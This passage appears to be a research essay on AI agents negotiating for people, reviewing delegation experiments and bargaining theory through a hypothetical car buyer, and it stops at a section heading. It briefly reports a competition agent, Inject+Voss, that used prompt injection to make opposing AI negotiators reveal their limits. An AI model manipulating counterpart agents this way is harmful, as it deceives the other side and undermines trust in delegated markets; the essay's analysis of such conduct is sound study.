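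All participants had the same goal, because each one's bonus was the average of what their buyer and seller agents gained, divided by 1,000. Gains of $2,500 and $1,500, for example, would earn a participant $2. An agent that failed to reach a deal gained nothing. Imas and colleagues chose this rule so that differences in taste would not affect the results. It could not exclude them completely, because one agent's gain reduced another participant's bonus. But if results varied between participants, the most likely causes were mistaken beliefs, habits and lack of skill, which a person has the least reason to want a delegate to copy.

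eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* adds further details. This summary is a weaker source than the researchers' own slides because eLLMo sells simulated AI shoppers and so has a commercial interest in the idea that instructions shape behaviour. eLLMo reports that 299 people wrote instructions and 304 negotiated without AI in a comparison group. Every agent ran on the same model. The researchers inserted each participant's text into a uniform template, then matched buyers' agents with a series of sellers' agents.

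Because the same agent met many others, it is possible to estimate how much each author contributed:

buyer's gain = average + effect of the buyer's author + effect of the seller's author + remainder

In this invented example, Ana and Ben each write a buyer's agent, Dana and Eli each write a seller's agent, and every buyer's agent meets every seller's agent. Each cell gives the buyer's gain.

| | Dana's seller | Eli's seller | Average |
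|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's buyer | $850 | $2,150 | $1,500 |
| Ben's buyer | $2,550 | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| Average | $1,700 | $2,300 | $2,000 |

Ben's agent gains $500 more than the overall average, and Ana's gains $500 less. Buyers gain $300 less than average against Dana's agent and $300 more against Eli's. From these effects alone, Ana's agent should gain 2,000 − 500 − 300 = $1,200 against Dana's. It actually gains $850, which leaves a remainder of −$350. The remainders in the other three pairings are the same size. Statisticians divide up variation by squaring such numbers, which gives 250,000 for the buyers' authors, 90,000 for the sellers' authors and 122,500 for the remainder. The authors together account for 340,000 of the total 462,500, or 73.5 percent of the variation.

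In the real experiment, the authors' share was about 73 percent, according to both Bronevetsky and eLLMo. eLLMo attributes the rest to randomness in the model, since even identical instructions produce a range of results. But the remainder in an equation like this also includes effects specific to a pairing. For example, two stubborn agents might do well against everyone else but deadlock with each other.

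### How much of the authors' share is temperament

The agents knew nothing about the people who wrote their instructions beyond the instructions themselves, so any influence of those people had to come through the text. Imas and colleagues checked this with text embeddings, which turn passages into lists of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The embeddings explained 63 percent of the variation, and the participants' measured characteristics explained about 17 percent. These figures overlap, because a timid person's timid wording counts towards both, and their sum would exceed the total share explained by who wrote the instructions.

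If all the percentages refer to the same total, measured characteristics account for less than a quarter of the variation that follows the author, and temperament for only part of that. eLLMo lists the characteristics as demographics, the Big Five, attitudes to risk and to waiting, behaviour in economic games, negotiating experience and a test of cognitive reflection. Bronevetsky names demographics, behaviour in the games and negotiating experience as the strongest predictors, which puts personality scores lower. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) gives personality more prominence in its abstract, which reports that personality traits shaped the agents' behaviour and that personality and gender had substantial explanatory power.

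They call the ability to get an AI to pursue one's goals "machine fluency". eLLMo goes further and attributes all of the variation that the measured characteristics don't explain, 83 percent, to systematic but unmeasured skill. That can't be right if about 27 percent has nothing to do with either author. The unexplained part of the authors' share may well include fluency. It may also include effort, since some people will have run many practice negotiations and others none, and parts of temperament that a questionnaire misses. The research on people bargaining in person also found large differences between individuals and few traits that explained them.

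Comparing each person's two playbooks could help narrow down the explanation. If Ana's temperament explains her results, she should do badly as both buyer and seller, whereas a single well-judged sentence might help her in only one role. eLLMo reports that participants instructed their buyers better than their sellers, so some of the skill seems to depend on the task.

### How the agents differed from people

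In the comparison group, people haggled with each other over the same car in real time, as either buyer or seller, with a bonus that again depended on the gain. eLLMo reports that results varied more among the agents, even though they all used the same AI model. The variance was 16.5 percent higher than among people, which makes the typical distance from the average about 8 percent larger.

Some of the extra spread probably comes from losing people's shared habit of splitting money evenly. About 35 percent of the deals between people split the $4,000 evenly, compared with about 14 percent of those between agents, and a fair number of agents left the seller with almost nothing. An even split feels fair to most people when they face each other, but playbook authors were paid more for larger gains, so they had little reason to include it. This could be a loss for Ana, who might have relied on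 the seller to settle for the middle if they had met in person.

The wider spread doesn't show that personal differences grew. Each person in the comparison group bargained with only one partner, so we can't tell how much of a result was due to the person, the partner or luck. The group therefore gives us no human figure to compare with the 73 percent. The closest is the 46 percent that Elfenbein and colleagues found in a different exercise.

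The gender results also make it hard to believe that agents simply bargained as their authors would have. Women selling the car in person did worse than men, but sellers' agents written by women did better than those written by men. No agent knew its author's gender. If instructions reproduced how people bargain face to face, they would have reproduced the gap too, perhaps in a weaker form. Perhaps women who hold back when asking for themselves don't hold back when briefing somebody else, as the executives in the experiment by Bowles and colleagues did better for a candidate they were mentoring. Imas and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the 2026 replication by Mazei, Bear and colleagues gives reason to be cautious about it.

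So Ana's and Ben's own playbooks would probably get them different prices from the same model, but it isn't safe to assume that Ben's price would be better.

### Markets for belongings and books

Anthropic's experiments seem to suggest the opposite. In December 2025, for Project Deal, Anthropic had its AI model Claude interview 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what manner. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent, gave everyone $100 to spend, and let the agents trade on Slack, the company's messaging platform, without consulting anyone.

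Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus copies counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods. One item was a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned.

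Claude also read the interviews and judged whether each person had asked for aggressive bargaining. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more. But these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Aggression made no significant difference to whether an item sold.

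Adjusting for asking prices tests only whether temperament has an effect beyond those prices. If Ben asks for high prices because he is combative, the adjustment removes part of his temperament's effect. But the aggressive sellers may simply have owned better things, and a comparison between different people's belongings can't easily separate the two explanations.

The finding about buyers is also less precise than it looks. Anthropic's p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers more than $3 an item or cost them more than $4. By comparison, having Opus instead of Haiku saved buyers $2.45 an item. Project Deal therefore shows that the model had an effect large enough to detect, but not that a delegate's manner matters less than its model when buying.

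That effect appeared for both buyers and sellers. Sellers earned $2.68 more for the same item with Opus than with Haiku, and people with Opus completed about two more deals each. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several buyers bid up the price, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

A manner can survive delegation while the price depends on something else, such as which model is selling. In a market where every agent was Opus, Rowan's agent, playing a cowboy, wiped away a tear and bought a broken folding bike for $65. When Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got $38.

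Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed in September and tested manner more directly, because the researchers set each agent's manner themselves. Employees each brought a book to give away, had a short chat with Claude about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. A Swedish news article, *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), reports that 201 employees in six offices took part. The researchers told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to care also about everyone getting a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

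Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, so these figures depend much less on luck than figures from a single market. Some of the considerate agents knowingly took books their principals had ranked lower so that every agent would get one, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news article. On average, this generosity left their principals only slightly worse off. The agents' incomplete knowledge of what people wanted to read hurt the results more than the way they traded.

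Project Swap measured what an instruction does when everything else about the principal stays the same, because the researchers assigned the two manners. It did not study people who choose their agent's manner themselves, who probably matter most here. Someone who would ask for a ruthless agent may also rank the books differently, or describe them in a way that helps the agent less.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

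Imas and colleagues found that who wrote an agent's instructions mattered a great deal and that better models made little difference. Anthropic found that the model had clear effects, while instructions about manner had small or undetectable ones. *Project Deal* acknowledges some tension between its findings and the car experiment. Several differences in design could explain the conflicting results.

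| | Agentic Interactions | Project Deal | Project Swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What agents traded | One car, with $4,000 to divide | Employees' belongings | Employees' books |
| Who set the manner | Participants, in their own playbooks | Participants, in a short interview | The researchers |
| What participants wanted | The largest gain | Whatever they told Claude | A book they would enjoy |
| Which models met | The same model on both sides | Opus and Haiku in two of four markets | Opus and Haiku, varied over many re-runs |

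Most of the disagreement arises because the experiments measured different things. An author's effect in the car experiment includes everything in the playbook: the opening offer, the pace of concessions, the point at which to walk away, and how clear the instructions are. Anthropic tested a single distinction, aggressive or not in Project Deal and ruthless or considerate in Project Swap. A playbook can matter a great deal even if that distinction predicts little. For example, "Be tough" and "open at $18,300 and never move by more than $200" would both count as aggressive but might produce quite different prices.

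Anthropic counted how many more deals people made with the stronger model by comparing each person's results with Opus to their results with Haiku. This isolates the model well because it sets aside everything else the person brought to the market. Imas and colleagues were trying to measure what people brought.

The findings about models also conflict less than they seem to. Because the surplus in the car experiment was fixed, giving both sides a better model could raise the average gain only if the agents reached deals they would otherwise have missed. In a slide, Imas and colleagues describe the result of trying better models as "not much of a difference", which is unsurprising if they changed the model for everyone at once. In Project Deal, where some agents faced a weaker model, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers but $18.63 from Opus buyers. Differences between the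 items may explain some of that gap, but the gap fits the idea that a strong model helps mainly when the other side has a weaker one.

Participants' words also reached the agents in different forms. In the car experiment, the researchers put each participant's text into the template verbatim. In Project Deal, Claude asked participants questions, and Anthropic used their answers to prepare the agents' instructions. Those instructions could easily have left out Ana's hesitations and included only a list of items, some prices and a note to be friendly.

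The market may have limited how much an agent's manner could achieve. Project Deal had more than 500 items for sale, so an agent that found a seller unpleasant or unyielding could buy from someone else. In the car experiment, pressure would have worked better because the only alternative to dealing with the other agent was an outside option that eliminated the whole $4,000. The participants in Project Deal were also colleagues trading cheap goods, with a median price of $12, and few would have wanted a reputation for cheating a workmate over so little.

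If a developer lets users write long playbooks, much of the users' beliefs, skill and temperament will probably carry over to their delegates, whether or not they want it to. Less should carry over from a short interview followed by instructions in a standard form. Delegates will still bargain differently, however, because people will name different prices.

### Disadvantages that people don't notice

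Project Deal gives some reason to doubt that users whose delegates bargain badly for them would notice and change something. Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants with Opus were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference was not significant.

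Participants also ranked what they had bought and sold in all four markets, without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, this split is consistent with either indifference or a real preference for Opus, so it is weak evidence that nobody could tell the difference. Even so, these participants could compare their results side by side, which a real user with only one result cannot do.

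The price differences were only a few dollars, and people may have noticed them without caring. The differences would be greater on larger purchases. A buyer with Opus saved $2.45 when the average price was about $20, or roughly 12 percent. Stanford HAI reports a smaller gap in simulated retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more. On a $20,000 car, 2 percent is $400 and 12 percent is $2,400. The percentage for a car might differ, but Ana would have trouble noticing even a $2,400 loss. If her delegate paid $21,200, she would see a price below her $22,000 limit and a friendly message from the seller.

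The same difficulty applies when the loss comes from Ana's own instructions. In Project Deal, Anthropic was responsible for the weaker model, and a company could disclose such a difference. Ana is unlikely to suspect a polite sentence that she wrote herself. Practice might help her, since she could change the sentence and see whether the price changed. But participants in the car experiment had unlimited practice and a financial reason to use it, and large differences between authors remained.

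### What a test of mirroring would need

None of these experiments tested a delegate instructed to copy its principal's measured temperament. Imas and colleagues measured participants' personalities but didn't give the agents the results. Participants in Project Deal asked for a bargaining style, which may have been their own or one they wished they had. Project Swap assigned ruthless agents to participants at random.

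To test mirroring, researchers would need the same people to bargain in person and through a delegate. Ana and Ben could each haggle with several sellers in person. A developer could then build two delegates for each of them, one from the transcripts and one given only that person's limits, and send all four to comparable sellers. Mirroring would have worked if the gap between Ana's and Ben's own results reappeared between the delegates built from transcripts and shrank between those given only limits. People who know Ana could also try to pick out her delegate's messages, because Rowan's cowboy shows that a recognisable manner is separate from a characteristic price.

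The result might not last. Bronevetsky expects differences between agents to narrow as developers train them to negotiate, because such agents should attend more to a principal's main directions and less to how they are phrased. He adds that differences could become much larger where principals want very different things. Both could happen, in which case Ana's nervous phrasing would stop costing her money, but an explicit wish to be generous to her neighbour would still change the deal.

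A test would also have to include the step where the user approves the deal. The agents in Project Deal closed their deals without asking anyone, whereas Muse checks with its user before doing anything consequential. If two identical delegates each bring back an offer of $20,500, Ana may accept at once out of relief, and Ben may send his back three times to demand another $500 off.

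## Which temperament gets the principal the best result

A delegate that doesn't copy Ana's or Ben's manner has to bargain in some other one. Suppose for now that both of them want only the best price for the car. Two large sets of simulated negotiations suggest which manner might get it. But according to economic theory, the best choice can change when the seller knows what kind of delegate is coming and can send one too.

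### How the AI negotiation competition worked

In early 2025, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues held a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In both rounds, every agent faced every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

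The negotiations over the table and the chair were only about price, while the contracts covered several issues that the parties could trade against each other. An agent that failed to reach a deal gained nothing in the price tasks and 500 points in the contract tasks, where the maximum was 3,500. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 OpenAI model far weaker than today's. The researchers told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation, so that its behaviour would come from the entrant's text.

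The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance, from 0 to 100. One researcher also rated a random fifth of the instructions. The two sets of ratings agreed well, at 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

These scores rate the agents' instructions, but the transcripts suggest that the agents followed those instructions, since warm agents asked more questions and said thank you more often. The scores also partly reflect strategy, because GPT-4.5 rated advice on ambitious opening offers as dominant and advice on leaving the other side with a good impression as warm.

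### What warmth and dominance earned

The table below converts the researchers' estimates into the approximate effect of 50 extra points of warmth or dominance, with the other score held constant. The columns for all negotiations include those that failed.

| Task | Warmth, all negotiations | Dominance, all negotiations | Warmth, agreements only | Dominance, agreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
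| Table | +$6 | no clear effect | −$6 | no clear effect |
| Chair | +$3 | +$3 | no clear effect | +$4 |
| Employment contract | +112 points | no clear effect | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | no clear effect | −90 points | no clear effect |

On average, agents gained about $28 on the chair and 1,900 points on the rental contract, so these effects are large enough to matter. Warm agents did better because they reached more deals. Only 63 percent of the rental negotiations ended in agreement, and 50 extra points of warmth were associated with about ten more deals per hundred negotiations.

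When warm agents reached a deal, they earned the same as cold agents or less. But some of their deals came from difficult negotiations in which colder agents would have reached no deal, and the terms available there may have been poor for anyone. The lower earnings therefore don't necessarily mean that warm agents conceded too much.

Warmth also increased joint value, the total value the two sides created, again because more pairs reached a deal. Among pairs that did, warmth made no clear difference to joint value, and dominance lowered it by less than half a percent. In Ana's case, a warm agent would be less likely to lose the car but no better at discovering the winter tyres.

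Counterparts were more satisfied after meeting a warm agent, but their satisfaction also depended mostly on whether they reached a deal. When they did, 50 points of warmth raised their rating by at most 0.02, and the average rating was nearly 5.7. The counterparts were AI agents, and they seem to have liked almost any deal about equally. Vaccaro and colleagues compared AI ratings with those of 228 human negotiators and found a respectable correlation of 0.58, but that leaves two thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Ana, who cares how the seller feels about being pressed, can learn little from these figures.

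In Vaccaro and colleagues' regression tables, dominance had no statistically significant effect on reaching a deal in any of the four tasks, and the estimate was slightly positive in both price tasks. This gives little support to their conclusion that dominance increases the risk of ending without a deal, which MIT Sloan's later article on the *PNAS* study, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, repeats. Dominant agents did have longer conversations, and longer conversations more often failed, but negotiations that are going badly tend to drag on anyway.

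The results therefore favour being both warm and dominant, at least when negotiating a price, which supports making Ana's delegate more dominant and Ben's warmer. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two qualities, so there is no sign that adding one reduces the benefit of the other.

This evidence is weaker than the number of negotiations suggests. The entrants chose their own instructions, and people who write warm ones may also write better instructions in general. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1 percent or less of the variation in what agents earned in single negotiations, so other things in the instructions could matter much more. The agent with the most points in the contract tasks worked through its goals, limits and likely trades before it started, and hid this reasoning from its counterparts. It also ranked second for counterpart satisfaction.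 Another agent, Inject+Voss, was among the best at claiming value because it used prompt injection (text that manipulates another AI) to make opponents reveal what they would accept. It ranked in the bottom 12 percent for counterpart satisfaction.

### What happens to a buyer who concedes quickly

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how agents concede. The researchers had five AI models bargain over 600 products, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the products, a deal could benefit both sides, and for the other 200, no price could. The seller always named the first price, and the agents had up to ten rounds.

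OpenAI's o3 got the largest share of the surplus both as a buyer, with 47 percent, and as a seller, with 77 percent. It also had the highest deal rate in each role, 98 percent as a buyer and 96 percent as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, and then lowered its price quickly enough to close deals. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model.

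Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved more like Ana. As a buyer, it gave up two thirds of its remaining room in an average round, and it kept only 24 percent of the surplus when it reached a deal. It also had the lowest deal rate, 86 percent, so being accommodating did not make agreement more likely. Counting the failed negotiations, Flash kept about 21 percent of the available surplus and o3 about 46 percent. With $4,000 at stake, those shares would be $840 and $1,850.

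Bergemann and colleagues attribute the poor result to fast concessions, which reveal how much the buyer would pay. A seller who starts high and lowers the price in steps is trying to find this out. The same model did respectably as a seller, with 58 percent of the surplus and a deal rate of 95 percent, so an accommodating manner seems to hurt mainly buyers.

All five models received the same advice on negotiating, so the differences in manner came from the models themselves. But o3 may have both bargained firmly and reasoned better, and with only five models it is hard to tell which explains its results. Anthropic likewise found in Project Swap that the choice of model mattered more than instructions to be ruthless. Firmness also had a downside for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded the least of any seller and got 73 percent of the surplus, but had the lowest deal rate, 92 percent.

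Some of o3's success would also trouble a scrupulous principal. In cases where no price could benefit both sides, 5 percent of sellers facing o3 still sold below their own limit, as did 11.5 percent of sellers using GPT-4.1. The opening prices also wouldn't work for a used car, since buyers wouldn't take seriously a seller who asked $54,000 for one with a trade-in value of $18,000.

### When warmth helps and when firmness does

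The two studies seem to support different manners, but much of the difference may come from how often agents failed to agree. In the competition, between a quarter and more than a third of negotiations failed, depending on the task. In the Yale simulations, agents missed between 2 and 14 percent of the beneficial deals. If warmth helps mainly by preventing failures, it helps less when failures are rare. Suppose Ana's delegate gains $2,000 whenever it reaches a deal. Raising its success rate from 68 to 78 percent would be worth $200 on average, and raising it from 97 to 98 percent only $20.

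Experiments with people also give mixed results. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one in which warm language cost negotiators money when they haggled over a price, and another in which displays of positive emotion made deals more likely and won concessions. In a third, anger won concessions only when the other side had poor alternatives. Ben's temper might therefore work on a seller who must sell the car by Friday, but fail with one who has another buyer. Vaccaro and Curhan treat the best mix of warmth and dominance as an open question, and expect it to vary with the task, the balance of power and the counterpart.

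The Yale results show how much the outcome can depend on the counterpart. As a seller, o3 took 88 percent of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68 percent against another copy of itself. As a buyer, it took 62 percent against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32 percent against its own copy. Most of the advantage that a negotiating manner seems to give against weaker opponents could disappear once everyone has a strong delegate.

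A human seller may react differently. *PieArena* (2026), a test built from business-school negotiation cases, compares AI agents with people in 167 sessions at an elite business school. The best agents performed at the level of MBA students, so a current delegate could plausibly negotiate as well as an ordinary car seller. But Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence as mixed on whether the seller would resent firmness more from a machine than from Ana.

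### Why a cautious person might want a bolder delegate

Ana may settle for a poor price because she fears losing the car. Economists represent this kind of caution by how much a person values additional money. Suppose a gain of *x* dollars is worth *x*ᵃ to the buyer and a gain of *y* dollars is worth *y*ᵇ to the seller. Someone with an exponent of 1 is risk-neutral and values a certain $2,000 as much as a 50% chance of $4,000. Someone with an exponent of 0.5 would prefer any certain amount above $1,000 to that gamble.

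John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) sets out some conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. For example, two parties in identical positions should do equally well. Nash proved that only one agreement meets them all, the one that maximises the product of what the two parties gain, measured by how much each values it. Here the gains add up to $4,000, so the solution maximises

*x*ᵃ × (4,000 − *x*)ᵇ

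The maximum is where *a*/*x* = *b*/(4,000 − *x*), which gives the buyer

*x* = 4,000 × *a*/(*a* + *b*)

If Ana has an exponent of 0.5 and the seller an exponent of 1, Ana gets a third of the surplus, or $1,333. A risk-neutral delegate in her place would have an exponent of 1 and get half, or $2,000.

The ratio *a*/*x* shows why caution costs money. It is roughly the largest chance of losing the deal that the buyer would accept to gain one more dollar. At an even split, Ana would accept a chance of 1 in 4,000 and the seller 1 in 2,000. The seller is more willing to hold out, so the price moves in the seller's favour. As Ana's gain shrinks, she has less to lose and becomes more willing to hold out, until at a gain of $1,333 both would accept the same risk.

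Nash's parties always reach agreement, so the $2,000 is better for Ana even by her own cautious standards. A real delegate that holds out will sometimes lose the car. With an exponent of 0.5, Ana would accept up to about an 18 percent chance of losing it to get $2,000 instead of a certain $1,333. If a firm delegate fails more often than that, she is better off with one as cautious as she is.

### Why the seller has to know about the delegate

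Nash's calculation assumes that each side knows how the other feels about risk. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why this knowledge matters. A negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, if the other side knows it. If Ana's delegate cannot pay more than $19,500 and the seller is sure of this, the seller has to choose between a gain of $1,500 and no deal. Ana could claim the same limit in person, but the seller would expect her to give way.

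Schelling describes two ways an agent can make such a commitment believable. The principal can give the agent instructions that are visible and hard to change, or the agent can have its own reasons for standing firm. An insurance company, for example, can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist, because it will face many more claims and needs a reputation for carrying out its threats.

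A delegate that needs Ana's approval can't commit her to much. When it refuses to go above $19,500, the seller can reply, "Ask her whether she'd pay $20,500." The approval step in a product like Muse protects users from expensive mistakes, but it also returns the decision to Ana, whose softness the delegate was supposed to correct for.

Economists later applied Schelling's idea to companies. John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), showed that an owner can earn more profit by hiring a manager who wants something other than profit. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, each unit costs $10, and the price is $100 minus the total number of units. If both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 30 units and earns $900. If only one owner also rewards the manager for sales, the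 rival expects that firm to produce more and cuts its own production. The best such reward raises that owner's profit to $1,012.50 and cuts the rival's to $506.25. But if both owners do this, both firms produce too much and earn $648 each.

Aggressive managers help here because rivals retreat in response. When firms compete by setting prices, they tend to match each other's cuts, and Fershtman and Judd found that owners then prefer managers who are less aggressive than the owners themselves. Likewise, when Ana buys the car, a hard delegate suits her if the seller yields to firmness, but a gentle one may do better if the seller answers every low offer with a stubborn one.

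Michael Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) examines what happens when the other side cannot see the agent's instructions. The seller then responds to what she believes Ana's delegate will do, and a private change in its settings doesn't alter that belief. Since Ana can't influence the seller by secretly making the delegate stubborn, she might as well give it whatever instructions work best against how she expects the seller to behave. In the simplest case, where the delegate costs nothing and serves Ana faithfully, the result is the same as if she were playing the game herself.

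"Playing the game herself" in Katz's sense means playing it well. The real Ana may rush to accept $21,200 because she can't bear the silence, and a calm delegate would improve on that even if the seller didn't know it existed. If the delegate's type is hidden, she loses only the extra advantage of the seller giving way in advance.

This gives a standard bargaining style an advantage over private settings. If sellers know that a product always concedes slowly, they may stop holding out for a hasty concession. When each user can choose how the product bargains, sellers can infer much less from its name and have to judge each delegate by its messages.

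### What happens when both sides send hard delegates

The seller can reason as Ana does. Suppose each side chooses a hard or a soft delegate. Two soft delegates split the surplus evenly. When a hard delegate meets a soft one, the hard one gets $3,000 and the soft one $1,000, the split Nash's formula gives for exponents of 1 and one third. Two hard delegates fail to agree with probability *p*, in which case both sides get nothing; otherwise they split the surplus evenly. In each cell, Ana's expected gain comes first.

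| | Seller's delegate is soft | Seller's delegate is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegate is soft | $2,000, $2,000 | $1,000, $3,000 |
| Ana's delegate is hard | $3,000, $1,000 | (1 − *p*) × $2,000 each |

If the seller's delegate is soft, Ana always does better with a hard one. If the seller's is hard, Ana gets $1,000 from a soft delegate and (1 − *p*) × $2,000 from a hard one, so the hard one is better whenever *p* is below 0.5. In that case both sides choose hard delegates whatever they expect the other to choose, and both can be worse off than if both had chosen soft ones. At *p* = 0.3, each expects $1,400 instead of $2,000. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

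When *p* is above 0.5, Ana and the seller each want a hard delegate only if the other's is soft. In the two stable outcomes, one side sends a hard delegate and the other a soft one, so each would like to commit to a hard delegate first. If neither can, they may choose unpredictably. At *p* = 0.75, hard and soft delegates do equally well when each side sends a hard one two thirds of the time. Each side then expects $1,333, and a third of the negotiations fail.

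Neither set of simulations measured *p* for pairs of deliberately hard agents. But the average failure rates, up to 14 percent in the Yale study and 37 percent in the competition, were all below half, so the prisoner's dilemma is the more likely danger. Consistent with that, among the 157 people who entered both rounds of the competition, agents became less warm and more dominant on average after people saw how their agents had performed against others.

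A delegate can be hard without giving up warmth, because hardness in this game means insisting on a larger share, which is a matter of dominance. Two hard delegates who are also courteous may fail less often. Cutting their chance of failure, *p*, from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise each side's expected gain from $1,400 to $1,800. The lower risk would also make hardness more attractive, so the temptation to be hard would remain.

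### Whether delegates could become known for cooperation

Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin's *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) argues that representatives can help people who don't trust each other cooperate. It focuses on litigation, where each side can share information and behave reasonably or obstruct the other at every step. The clients may never meet again, but a lawyer whose reputation for cooperation is valuable to their career will not sacrifice it to win one case.

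Suppose Ana and the seller must each name a representative before bargaining starts, and each can switch after seeing the other's choice. Ana names someone known to be cooperative. If the seller names a hard bargainer, Ana switches to one too, and at *p* = 0.3 each side expects $1,400. If the seller also names a cooperative representative, each side gets $2,000, so the seller has no reason to start with a hard bargainer. The client must also be unable to make the representative bargain hard partway through, so Gilson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyer must be willing to withdraw from a case rather than betray the other side's trust.

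They recognised that this can fail. Observers may not be able to tell obstruction from legitimate firmness, and a client may suspect that a lawyer who gets on well with the other side is too friendly with it. They thought cooperation was more likely in specialised communities, such as divorce lawyers who work in the same area and meet repeatedly, than in large commercial cases.

An AI provider has some advantages over a lawyer here. A delegate with millions of users takes part in more negotiations in a day than a lawyer does in a lifetime, so counterparts could learn quickly how it behaves. The provider's future business is also worth far more than any one user's extra $1,000. Researchers can test a product by repeatedly sending it identical offers, which no law firm would allow.

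But the provider would have to control how its delegates bargain. If Ben can tell his delegate to be merciless, the seller can't rely on the provider's brand. The provider can also change the model overnight, which would make its reputation out of date. Sellers also have to know which delegate they are dealing with, and they often won't if the messages come from the user's own account. Finally, providers are under commercial pressure to favor hard bargaining, because "saves buyers $1,000 more" is easier to advertise than a record of fair dealing with strangers.

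Technical proof could replace some of the missing trust. In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) models a market in which software enforces the mandates of both sides' agents. Proof that an agent followed its rule reassures the other side only if it covers the point in dispute. A seller who suspects that Ana's delegate has orders to squeeze sellers learns little from proof that it followed those orders, and needs proof that the orders themselves were restrained. Xie also finds that sellers may provide too little proof, because part of the benefit goes to buyers, who no longer have to check everything themselves.

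Even two delegates that try to be fair can fail to agree. In Xie's model, both may follow the same rule of splitting the surplus evenly but start from different estimates of what the item is worth. Suppose Ana's delegate knows that her limit is $22,000 and guesses that the seller would accept $17,000, so it calculates a fair price of $19,500. The seller's delegate knows that the seller's limit is $18,000 and guesses that Ana would pay $24,000, so it calculates a fair price of $21,000. Unless the delegates share evidence or allow for being wrong, each will mistake the other for a hard bargainer.

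A provider might find it easier to become known for honesty than for softness. A delegate that never invents a rival offer, never sets a false deadline and always keeps its word can still insist on $19,500. The seller could believe such a delegate when it says a price is final, which would prevent some failures without reducing Ana's share.

### What a copied manner gives away

A delegate that copies Ana's manner gives the seller information about her. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) deals with a version of this problem, in which an agent does the shopping and sellers infer what the buyer would pay. A seller can start to infer this from tone alone. Suppose that 40 of every 100 buyers would pay $22,000 for the car and the other 60 would pay no more than $20,000. A seller who has to name one final price does better with $20,000, because everyone buys and the seller gains $2,000 on each sale.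 At $22,000, the seller would gain $4,000 from each of only 40 buyers, an average of $1,600 across all 100.

Suppose that 24 of the 40 eager buyers write apologetic messages, and 12 of the other 60 do. Two thirds of the buyers who apologise would pay $22,000, so the seller gains an average of $2,667 by asking them for that price. Ana would have gained $2,000 at the lower price, but her delegate's apology costs her all of it, even though the delegate never mentioned her limit. The 12 apologetic buyers who won't go above $20,000 lose the car.

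The seller can act on a belief about apologetic people even if it's wrong. Ana's manner may also show that she gives way under pressure, even if it shows nothing about her limit, and that is just as useful to a seller deciding how long to hold out.

A seller can learn more from a buyer's pattern of concessions than from her tone. Suppose Ana always raises her offer by half the distance to her limit. Her delegate copies the habit and offers $18,000, then $20,000, then $21,000. The increases halve from $2,000 to $1,000, so the seller can expect increases of $500 and $250 next and work out that the offers are heading for $22,000. A seller with enough of Ana's old messages could also practise on a simulation of her before the negotiation, though such simulations can be wrong about what a person would do.

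If every buyer's delegate wrote in the same tone and conceded at a pace unrelated to the buyer's limit, the seller would learn nothing from the tone or the pace. A correcting delegate protects its principal less than this if it adjusts its manner to each person. For example, if it is firmest when its principal is short of money, sellers will be able to tell from its firmness which buyers are short of money.

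Hiding this information doesn't help every buyer. Xie cites a field experiment by Dubé and Misra (2023), who estimated that, compared with the best single price, personalised prices raised the seller's expected profit by 19 percent and lowered the total benefit to consumers by 23 percent, yet more than 60 percent of consumers paid less. A buyer who really can't afford more than $19,000 may want the seller to find that out, and a delegate that sounds like everyone else's makes that limit harder to show.

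## What the duties of human representatives imply

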